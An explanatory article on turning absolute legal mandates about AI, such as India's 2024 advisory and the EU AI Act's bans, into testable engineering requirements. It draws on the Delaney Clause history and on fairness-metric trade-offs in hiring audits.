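# Turning absolute legal mandates into engineering specifications for AI systems

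## What absolute mandates are and why they cannot be met literally

An absolute mandate is a rule that requires zero occurrences of something. Rules about artificial intelligence often require that a system show no bias, reveal no personal data or produce no unlawful content. No working system can guarantee any of these. A team that still has to comply needs a specification, which is a written requirement precise enough to test whether the system meets it.

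On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory that is an unusually pure example of an absolute mandate. *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) addressed "intermediaries", the Indian legal term for services that carry other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. It required them to ensure that their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination", and that AI models running on those systems did not let users publish or share "any unlawful content". The ministry did not say how to measure either. It also required anyone offering an "under-testing / unreliable" model to Indian users to get explicit government permission first, asked for a compliance report within 15 days and warned of possible prosecution.

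A chatbot's answer prompted the advisory. A journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. By The Wire's account, it said yes, but hedged when asked the same question about Donald Trump or Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, responded within 12 hours. His post, quoted in Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024), described "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's IT Rules, which lists what platforms must tell their users not to post, from defamation and obscenity to misinformation. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, read the advisory as part of an effort to tighten control over foreign technology companies before the coming national election.

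The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the compliance report, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It kept the ban on unlawful content and the labels for unreliable models. It also kept the bias clause, which the lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, lists among the surviving duties. Tripathy doubted that anyone could comply with this clause absolutely. Some biases show up only in use, and most Indian languages give nouns a gender, so a bias check built for English won't work for them. Advisories are not binding in India, but Tripathy thinks ignoring this one is risky because the platforms' safe harbour (legal protection for those who followed a stated procedure or standard) depends on the same due diligence.

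### Why nobody can deliver zero

"Any bias" has more than one reasonable reading, and the readings conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Those shares are called base rates, meaning how common qualified people, or violations, are before any selection or filtering. A tool that picks exactly the qualified applicants selects women at two-thirds of the rate for men, which looks like bias if the test is equal selection rates. If the tool instead selects 50 of each, it rejects ten qualified men and accepts ten unqualified women, which looks like bias if the test is equal treatment of equally qualified people. Researchers have proved that several common fairness measures conflict in a similar way whenever base rates differ, except in a few special cases.

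Filters miss some unlawful content (false negatives) and remove some lawful content (false positives). If a platform receives ten million posts a day, one in a thousand of them unlawful, a filter that catches 95% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the lawful ones will miss 500 unlawful posts and remove 99,900 lawful ones every day. A stricter filter would miss fewer unlawful posts but remove more lawful ones. Deleting lawful content is called over-removal, and the chatbot equivalent, refusing legitimate requests, is called over-refusal.

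Even if a system never broke the rule, testing could not prove it, because every test is finite. A model with a violation rate (the share of outputs that break the rule) of one in a thousand has a better than one-in-three chance of passing a thousand test prompts without a failure.

Some people also deliberately try to make the system break the rule. A test set usually samples ordinary use, but attackers look for cases it left out, perhaps by rewording a refused request as fiction or translating it into another language. One success is enough to violate an absolute mandate, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a hundred independent attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time.

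When a mandate bans unlawful content, sometimes nobody yet knows whether a given item breaks it. A sentence accusing a politician of taking bribes may be defamatory or lawful depending on whether it is true, and finding out can take a trial. Chandrasekhar, a minister, pronounced on Gemini's answer in half a day, but his post was not a court ruling. The Internet Governance Project also doubted whether the IT Rules covered AI models.

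Better engineering reduces a filter's errors and closes some of the gaps that attackers use, but it can't reconcile two readings of "bias" or predict how a judge will rule. Real systems therefore have residual violations, which are violations that still occur when a system meets its specification. Someone ends up choosing roughly how many to allow, even if they don't write the number down.

### A precedent: the Delaney Clause

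American food regulators spent nearly forty years working this out for pesticides. In 1958 Congress overhauled the law on food additives and included the Delaney Clause, under which no additive counts as safe, in any amount, if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently allowed small quantities of Aramite, a cancer-causing pesticide, in food. Representative James Delaney wanted that door "slammed shut and locked", in a speech the Ninth Circuit quotes in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Scientific witnesses told Congress that they could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, so zero looked like the only defensible limit. In 1960 Congress put nearly identical words into the law on colour additives.

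In practice, "none" meant "less than the instruments can detect", and that amount kept falling as laboratories improved. *Numbers, Numbers Everywhere* (Felsot, 1998) recounts that in the early 1950s laboratories could detect pesticides in soil and plants at parts per million, but few could detect parts per billion. By 1998, detecting parts per billion was routine, and detecting parts per trillion was increasingly so. Felsot gives the example of the weedkiller atrazine, which laboratories found in 1–2% of sampled midwestern wells when they reported concentrations down to one part per billion, and in 46% when they reported down to 0.003 parts per billion. The atrazine had probably been there all along, at levels below the drinking-water limits.

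The list of known carcinogens was also growing. Hutt (1985) observed in *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation* that low levels of carcinogens contaminated the entire food supply, so the FDA now had to set acceptable amounts. Hutt was not neutral (he later represented the cosmetics trade association in court), but there was little dispute about the chemistry.

Literal enforcement also had perverse effects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the limits for pesticides in food, would not approve newer pesticides that had tested as possible carcinogens, even when they seemed safer than the old ones and left smaller residues, as they often did. Older and apparently more dangerous pesticides, approved before anyone knew they caused cancer, stayed on the market because cancelling them required proof of "unreasonable risk". Resources' *Resolving the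 Delaney Paradox* describes the agency as caught in a Catch-22.

Both agencies responded by reading a numerical threshold into the law. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA announced that any risk below one in a million was *de minimis*, a legal term for something too trivial to warrant legal attention. In 1988 the EPA adopted a negligible-risk policy for pesticide residues in processed food, using the same one-in-a-million threshold.

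The courts rejected both readings. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), which concerned the colour-additive version of the clause, the D.C. Circuit judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They cited an industry comparison in which eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk. They also accepted that the ban might make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that causes no cancer but carries a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect. They still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had taken an "extraordinarily rigid" position. The FDA also argued that a dye posing so little risk did not "induce cancer" within the meaning of the law, but the judges saw this as the same exception in different words.

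The Ninth Circuit followed in 1992, in a case about four pesticides and the original food clause. The EPA had argued that its approach was more sensible than the statute. The judges did not dispute this, but wrote that any change was "for Congress to direct".

Congress did so in August 1996, when the EPA was about to cancel a large number of pesticide uses. The Food Quality Protection Act left the Delaney Clause standing but moved pesticide residues out of it and under a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The statute contains no numerical level of safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*. However, a House committee wrote in its report that it expected the EPA to go on treating a one-in-a-million lifetime risk as negligible. The courts had refused to accept that figure from the agencies, but it became the working rule once legislators had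 endorsed it. The phrase "reasonable certainty of no harm" comes from a 1958 committee report on the original law, in which the committee added that safety cannot require proof "beyond any possible doubt", so Congress already had a workable standard when it chose zero for carcinogens that year.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 "as a matter of law", because the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that humans do not share. In the same notice, FDA (2025) said the available science does not support claims of a risk to people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to reformulate, and makers of ingested drugs have until 18 January 2028.

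A company that writes its own tolerance into an absolute rule is doing roughly what the FDA did in 1986, but with less authority. Unlike the FDA, it can adopt a threshold as an engineering target without claiming that the law permits anything below it.

### The case for absolute wording

Legislators can have a reason to choose an absolute rule over a small numerical limit, because requiring zero risk signals a priority in a way that allowing a one-in-a-million risk does not. The judges of the D.C. Circuit plainly disliked the result they reached, but they still found the choice of an absolute rule comprehensible. Congress was alarmed about cancer and may have wanted to calm the public by showing "strong resolve".

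A stated tolerance also tends to become an allowance. If the platform with ten million daily posts is told that 0.1% of them may be unlawful, it has permission for 10,000 unlawful posts a day, even if the people defamed in them object. Defenders of the Delaney Clause made a similar argument. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary in 1960, reasoned that because people could not avoid some carcinogens, there was all the more reason not to add others deliberately.

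An absolute mandate can also shift the burden of proof. A firm facing a rule of zero has to account for every failure, whereas under a looser rule the regulator may have to show that the failures did harm. The food law went further and put the burden on the firm before any sale. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, treats the requirement that safety "be proven, not presumed" as central to the 1958 reforms. In the Indian advisory, the permission requirement and the compliance report put the burden on firms. The ministry dropped both but kept the absolute wording, which then had less force.

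Absolute wording can mislead the public it is meant to reassure. The environmental writer Donella Meadows (1996) admired the "clear, brave language" of the Delaney Clause but thought it was probably just as well that the clause no longer deceived people into believing their food was risk-free. The D.C. Circuit's explanation also rested on two conditions that do not always hold. Legislators thought that the ban would do little harm, since colours in food had no value beyond "eye appeal", and that Congress could correct any mistake. A ban on "any unlawful content" fits the first condition badly because strict enforcement harms lawful speech. On the second, MeitY revised its advisory within two weeks but kept the bias clause.

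### From mandate to decision

Turning an absolute mandate into a specification that an engineer can build to and a lawyer can defend takes a chain of seven links. The FDA built a complete chain for a provision closely related to the Delaney Clause. In 1962 Congress allowed cancer-causing drugs in animal feed, provided that they did not harm the animals and that approved methods of examination found "no residue" in the resulting food. The table defines each link and gives the FDA's version, as the Office of Legal Counsel describes it.

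| Link | Definition | The FDA's version for "no residue" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The words of the rule, with no stated tolerance | No residue of the drug in food from the animal |
| Legal duty | What a particular party must do or show, once lawyers have read those words in context | The drug's sponsor must supply a detection method, and the FDA must find that approved methods will reveal no residue |
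| Construct | The thing the mandate is about, before anyone has decided how to measure it | Added cancer risk to people who eat the food |
| Metric | The quantity measured in place of the construct | Concentration of the residue in each edible tissue |
| Threshold | The value of the metric that separates acceptable from unacceptable | The concentration that keeps a person's whole diet within "no significant risk" |
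| Test | The procedure that produces a value for the metric | A laboratory method that can "reliably measure and confirm" residue at or above the threshold |
| Decision | What follows from the result, and who takes it | The FDA approves or refuses the drug |

The full pass rule, with its metric, threshold, test data, sample size and decision, is the acceptance criterion.

The FDA was treating any tissue below the threshold as containing "no residue", even if the approved method had detected some. In 1995, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the agency could not do this, because any residue the method detects is a residue, however harmless. But the office also found that the FDA could reject a method for being too insensitive, and had no duty to adopt a more sensitive one whenever it became available. The agency could therefore still allow some residue through its choice of method,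 though not through its definition of "no residue". Representative Leonor Sullivan had objected to this in 1962, warning that new tests too often revealed residues that older ones had missed. She cited the $10 million cost of taking hormone-treated chickens off the market, but her amendment to strike the exception failed.

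## Reading the mandate as a legal duty and writing it as a requirement

Before choosing a metric, a team has to know what duty the law imposes, because a system built to meet one duty can fail another. The wording of the mandate is often a poor guide. A rule that requires a platform to ensure that nobody shares unlawful content might make the platform liable for every unlawful post, or it might instead require the platform to try hard to prevent such posts, run a sound moderation operation, or take posts down when someone reports them.

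### Four kinds of duty

A duty of result requires a party to bring about an outcome, and effort does not excuse failure. The Delaney Clause imposed such a duty by making a cancer-causing additive unlawful however carefully its maker had studied it. The specification for a duty of result measures the outcome itself, and a low average failure rate is only a partial defence because each failure can be a breach. Removing a capability is usually safer than making it fail less often. For example, a company that must never reveal customers' home addresses does better to deny its chatbot access to them than to train the chatbot to withhold them.

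Under a duty of reasonable or best efforts, a party must take the steps that a careful party in its position would take, and a bad outcome does not prove a breach. A specification for such a duty lists safeguards, compares them with what others in the industry use and records why the team rejected the alternatives. Measured outcomes still matter as evidence that the safeguards work. The EU's AI Act has such a duty on staff training. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, companies must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in any staff member.

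A duty to run a proportionate management system concerns the organisation more than the model. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, to have a quality management system. Providers may scale it to their size but must keep the rigour needed for compliance. A specification for this duty covers who reviews what, how often, and what records they keep. A missing log could be a breach, but a single bad output is little evidence that the provider has failed in this duty.

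A notice-based duty begins when someone tells the party about a violation. In India, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025), platforms must remove unlawful information once a court order or a government notification gives them "actual knowledge" of it. The specification needs a channel for receiving notices, a time limit and an event that starts it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, report that American and British rules now give platforms 48 hours to remove AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

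A platform can realistically achieve near-perfect compliance with a notice duty because it can count and track its notices. But it can meet every deadline while the harm continues. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight of the 50, all women, were live. The researchers criticize the EU's rules because they apply only after the harm and rely on victims to find and report the images. A removal deadline is therefore a poor specification for "no unlawful content", even if it is all the law requires.

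### How the AI Act's data clause changed

Legislators sometimes change the type of duty while a law is in draft. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Read literally, that is a duty of result, and no large dataset could satisfy it because people who label data disagree and records go out of date.

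The Council, which represents the member states, proposed in 2022 that data be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". Parliament preferred that data be "appropriately vetted for errors". The final Article 10, adopted in 2024, uses the Council's phrase and requires data to be "sufficiently representative", with all these requirements applied in view of the system's intended purpose. The 2026 amendments changed other paragraphs of Article 10 but kept this wording.

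Each version calls for a different specification. Suppose a team has 200,000 labelled job applications, checks a random 1,000 and finds 30 wrong labels, an error rate of about 3%. A single wrong label is enough to fail the 2021 wording. Under Parliament's wording, the check itself might be most of what the team needs. Under the final wording, the team has to ask whether it could do better. If a second reviewer would cut the rate to 1%, the team needs a reason not to hire one or, if it does, a reason to stop there. The Act does not settle whether cost is a good enough reason, and "best extent possible" sounds more demanding than "reasonable". The reference to intended purpose eases the requirement somewhat, since a misspelt hobby hardly matters in a tool that ranks nurses by their qualifications.

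### The 2026 ban on sexual-image generators

The 2026 regulation also added two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. The Council introduced them in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and Parliament separately included a ban on non-consensual intimate content.

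The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* presents it without conditions, saying that such systems "cannot be placed on the market". The legal text is narrower, and whether the ban covers most image generators depends on their safeguards.

The ban covers two kinds of system that companies put on the market. The first is intended to produce the banned material, such as an app for undressing people in photographs without their consent, and adding a filter does not make it lawful. The second lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider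 observes or others report. A general-purpose image generator with good safeguards is therefore legal even if someone occasionally gets a banned image out of it. Users, whether people or companies, break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

A recital, part of the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. It gives no figure for "sufficiently". The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider will need test results as well as a list of filters. The recital's examples include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so the expected standard may become clearer.

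Legislators also wrote some of the definitions that a company usually has to write itself. The ban on intimate material excludes cartoonish bodies, and it excludes edits, such as a brightness change, that expose no more than the original image did. For child abuse material, another recital describes testing a system's compliance as a legitimate use where national law provides a "without right" defence. This matters because a provider cannot demonstrate its safeguards if the test is itself a crime.

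### Weakening a goal that is too ideal

Once a team knows its duty, it still needs a version of the goal that it can achieve. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do, has a method for this. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier observed that early goal statements tend to be too ideal because they assume that people and devices behave as they should. Their method starts with a list of obstacles.

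An obstacle is a condition that could occur and would defeat the goal. Formally, given a goal G and the known facts D about the setting, a condition O is an obstacle if D does not rule it out and D and O together imply that G is false. A list of obstacles is complete if D, together with the absence of every obstacle on the list, implies G.

Analysts find obstacles by negating the goal and working backwards. For a platform with a text generator, the negated goal is that a user shares unlawful text that the generator wrote. For that to happen, the generator has to write the text, the output filter has to pass it and the user has to post it. The filter might pass it because it handles the language badly, because the user split the request into harmless-looking parts, or because the text contains an accusation against a politician that nobody at the company can check. Better filtering would help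 with the first two of these problems but not the third.

The team then chooses a response to each obstacle. It can prevent the obstacle, for instance by switching the generator off in languages the filter handles badly. It can also make the obstacle rarer, repair the damage afterwards, or give the decision to someone else, such as a human reviewer who checks accusations of crime. If obstacles remain, the team weakens the goal by covering fewer cases or requiring less in them. The platform's goal might become that the generator produces no content in certain named categories in the languages it supports, and that staff remove any it does produce within a day of a report.

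The weakened goal still contains an absolute term, "nothing". *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004), by Letier and van Lamsweerde, addresses this by attaching a measurable quantity to each goal, treating that quantity as a random variable and stating the degree of satisfaction as a probability. In their ambulance dispatch example, the goal that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes becomes a goal of meeting that time for, say, 95% of calls.

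Equations then connect the figure for the whole goal to the figures for its parts. If the generator writes unlawful text in one answer in 1,000, and the filter misses 5% of those texts, unlawful text reaches the user in one answer in 20,000. To get to one in 100,000, the team could cut the generator's rate to one in 5,000 or the filter's miss rate to 1%.

The method has two limits here. First, a team can't know that its list of obstacles is complete when attackers are looking for new ones. The EU's ban eases this a little, since providers must consider foreseeable misuse but not misuse that requires significant technical modification. Second, a weakened goal is only an engineering target under a duty of result, as the FDA learned in court, and the team should keep the original goal on file beside it. If the law imposes only an efforts duty, a well-argued weakened goal may be a fair statement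 of what it requires.

### One duty, several valid translations

The law often leaves room for more than one achievable version of a duty. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2026), in *Engineering the law-machine learning translation problem*, make this the starting point of a method for developing machine-learning models. They call each technical way of implementing a duty an operationalisation, and they argue that nobody can tell in advance how choosing one will affect a model's accuracy or its performance on other duties. Their answer is to build several versions and compare them, in five stages:

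1. Lawyers identify the duties that apply and commit to a reading of each. With requirements engineers, they turn the duties into requirements.
2. Lawyers and data scientists find one or more operationalisations of each requirement, and choose a metric or rule of thumb for judging it.
3. Data scientists combine compatible operationalisations into sets and train models on each set.
4. The whole team compares the models on every measure to see what each choice costs elsewhere.
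5. The team selects a model and writes the legal justification for it.

Hanson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose model flags transactions for suspected money laundering. To avoid sex discrimination, the bank could delete the gender column before training, or it could go further and adjust the model's borderline decisions to bring results for men and women closer together. Lawyers could defend either choice. The bank could also either leave customers' identifying details as they were or blur them until each record matched at least six others. With two types of model to try, the bank had eight combinations to choose from.

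Some legal duties are easier to meet by changing who does the work. For example, customers may have a right to contest automated decisions. Instead of writing a requirement for the model, the bank had people decide whether to freeze or close an account, then argued that the right did not apply.

The example shows how the procedure works, but it is weak evidence that the results would satisfy a regulator. The bank is fictional, and its team assumed how explainable each type of model was and graded the risk of re-identifying customers in words, from "very low" to "very high". Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that even a good score can make compliance plausible but cannot show that no breach occurred. A model that treats men and women alike on average may still discriminate against a particular woman, who has her own right to complain.

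The lawyers commit to a reading of the law at the start to avoid "perverse incentives", since a team that already knows which model performs best will be tempted to choose a reading that favors it. That temptation may return in the last stage, when the team writes its justification after seeing the results. A dated record of the original reading would make any later change visible.

### How many organisations do this

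Little evidence exists on how many organisations have a process of this kind. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, mainly in Germany, and surveyed 15 practitioners about the AI Act. Only one respondent's organisation had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements. Another 40% of respondents described experiments or changes to existing processes, and 27% said their organisations were monitoring developments. Compliance work was mostly manual, and no organisation collected evidence automatically.

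One in 15 is very weak evidence about organisations in general. Even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. But the researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and mailing lists, and they warn that the sample leans towards organisations already interested in the Act. That probably makes the results look better than they would across all organisations. The survey shows that some interested organisations lack a process, but not how common that is.

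*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free online tools and collected 48 reports from eight of them. The recommendations often repeated the legal duty instead of turning it into a requirement that specifies who should act, what document to produce or which control to install. Many reports also failed to establish the user's role under the Act, even though the duties depend on that role.

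A research tool called TERE4AI does better at drafting. It reads a system's documentation and writes requirements that each cite a provision of the Act. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports that five AI ethics experts rated 37 of these requirements, and a majority found nearly all of them correct and complete. The tool divided Article 10(2), a single paragraph, into ten separate norms, so a team that writes one requirement per paragraph will miss some. But drafting is of limited use until someone has settled the system's legal status, and the experts could not agree on that for one of the two systems in the study, a medical imaging tool. Three considered it high-risk, one thought the Act banned it and one could not tell.

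### A requirement record for "unlawful content"

A requirement record is a short document that states one duty, its source and who is responsible for it. The Indian advisory's sentence on unlawful content is a good test because its wording is stricter than the law behind it. According to Tripathy's summary of the March 2024 revision, platforms' AI tools should not permit users to share content that Rule 3 of the IT Rules prohibits. Tripathy treats this as a restatement of the rule, so the rule's wording matters more.

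Rule 3(1)(b) requires platforms only to make reasonable efforts to influence what their users share. In the text published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, a platform "shall make reasonable efforts to cause the user" not to share the listed kinds of content. Before the government amended the rule in October 2022, platforms only had to inform users of the prohibitions, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2022).

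Vipra and Kumar note in *Amendments to IT Rules, 2021* that the 2022 amendment also tells platforms to "ensure compliance" with their own terms of use. Those terms have to prohibit the same content, so a government lawyer could argue that platforms must ensure that nobody posts it. That reading would make the words "reasonable efforts" redundant, which is a good reason to doubt it, but a cautious team would still write the question down.

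The record below is for a fictional social network that has eight million registered users in India and licenses its chatbot from another company.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mandate | AI tools must not permit users to share unlawful content (advisory of 15 March 2024) |
| Legal source | Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, 2021, as amended in October 2022; counsel checks for later amendments before each release |
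| Duty type | Reasonable efforts. Removal after a court order or government notification, under Rule 3(1)(d), is a notice duty with its own record |
| Scope | Text and images that users in India make with the chatbot and share on the network |
| Construct | Content in the categories that Rule 3(1)(b) lists |
| Owner | Head of trust and safety; the general counsel answers for the legal reading |
| Open questions | Does "ensure compliance" raise the duty above reasonable efforts? Does "unlawful" cover the whole list, or only content that also breaks another law? Does the duty cover an answer that a user stores but never posts? |

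The construct is the entry most likely to cause problems. The list in Rule 3 includes misinformation, and many false statements break no other law. If the team adopts the whole list, it will count more violations and its filter will remove more lawful speech, but the narrower reading may fall short of the rule. The third question arises because the rule covers storing and displaying content as well as publishing it.

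A smaller company would find it harder to determine whether the advisory applied to it. The minister said on social media that it applied only to significant platforms, a category that for social networks starts at five million registered users in India. Tripathy notes that such posts have no legal force and recommends that every intermediary heed the advisory.

The chatbot's supplier is not an intermediary, but Tripathy expects platforms to pass the burden on through contracts that require audits, warranties and promises to cover losses. The supplier's lawyers should read these clauses closely, because a warranty that the model produces no unlawful content would commit the supplier to a duty of result, even though the platform itself may owe only reasonable efforts.

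## Choosing measures for "no bias"

A requirement record names a construct, such as "no bias", which a team has to express as a number before testing for it. The common measures of bias conflict when base rates differ between groups, so the team has to decide which ones to hold equal across groups.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a hiring tool screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each, with 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B. The tool has the same true positive rate for both groups, selecting 80% of the qualified people in each. It also has the same precision for both, because 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

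The tool selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from group A, and 160 qualified and 40 unqualified people from group B. Group A has 500 unqualified applicants in total and group B has 800, so the false positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects) is 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this gap is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the base rate of qualified people in a group, then:

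false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

When precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. A more accurate tool narrows this gap but doesn't close it. With 95% on both measures, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. In the original example, the team could equalise the false positive rates at 20% by having the tool select 160 unqualified people from group B, but then only half of the people selected from that group would be qualified.

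Tools that produce scores run into the same problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, whichever group they belong to. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unqualified people. The paper proves that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates, and that it can come close to meeting them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

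The example gives a short version of the proof. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. If the average score is x for qualified people and y for unqualified people in both groups, then group A requires 500x + 500y = 500, and group B requires 200x + 800y = 200. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the tool gives every qualified person the top score and everyone else zero.

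This work grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both sets of figures could be right because the two sides used different measures and recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

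### What each measure protects

The table applies four measures to the hiring example.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Whom it protects | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% | Members of a group that the tool might shut out | Nobody has a reliable record of who is qualified, or the opportunity requires no qualification |
| True positive rate: share of qualified people selected | 80% | 80% | Qualified people who might miss out | Later records show who was qualified, and a missed opportunity is the main harm |
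| False positive rate: share of unqualified people selected | 20% | 5% | In hiring, mostly the employer; in fraud detection, innocent people | Selection brings a penalty, such as an investigation |
| Precision: share of selected people who are qualified | 80% | 80% | Whoever relies on the selection, and selected people whose merit others might doubt | Someone acts on the result without checking further |

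Calibration suits a tool whose users see the score, such as a doctor reading a risk estimate. If a score of 0.7 corresponds to a different actual risk for men than for women, the doctor will misjudge the risk for one group.

Three of the four measures depend on knowing who was qualified, and an employer rarely knows this about the people it rejected. Performance reviews cover only the people it hired, and a biased manager may have written them. If managers underrate women, a tool that selects 80% of the women they consider qualified will still pass over good candidates. The selection rate avoids this problem because it requires only the number of applicants and the number selected. But it can't show whether a gap between groups comes from an unfair tool or a real difference in qualifications.

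A team should choose its measure, like its reading of the law, before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can search for the measure that makes the system look fairest. It should also record the results for the other measures. In the example, an employer that reported only precision would not disclose that group B's selection rate was less than half of group A's.

### The four-fifths rule

American employment practice mostly relies on selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just passes. The tool in the worked example has a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and fails, even though its precision and true positive rate are the same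 for both groups. To reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, it would have to select 400 people from group B, where only 200 are qualified.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". It is not the legal test for discrimination, and a ratio alone is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide about half the time. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, even though chance would almost never produce that gap.

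The result also depends on whether the employer compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the impact ratio is 0.92, but women fail five times as often as men.

Federal agencies have meanwhile retreated from disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the rule. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funds. These steps did not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and Congress wrote the doctrine into that law in 1991. Job applicants can therefore still sue private employers, and states can enforce their own laws. An employer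 that stopped calculating impact ratios because of the federal changes would lose early warning of private lawsuits and state enforcement.

### New York City: published ratios without a threshold

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to report impact ratios but sets no minimum. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with this law, but anyone suing under a different law could use that ratio as evidence.

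For tools that select people, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. For tools that score people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a large gap if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves that both average 50 points, with standard deviations of 10 and 8. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only people with more than 65 points would interview 6.7% of the first group and 3.0% of the second, a ratio of less than 0.5.

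Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, but none of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

The data behind the ratios were often weak. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit with few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the ratios didn't measure how the tool treats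 real people.

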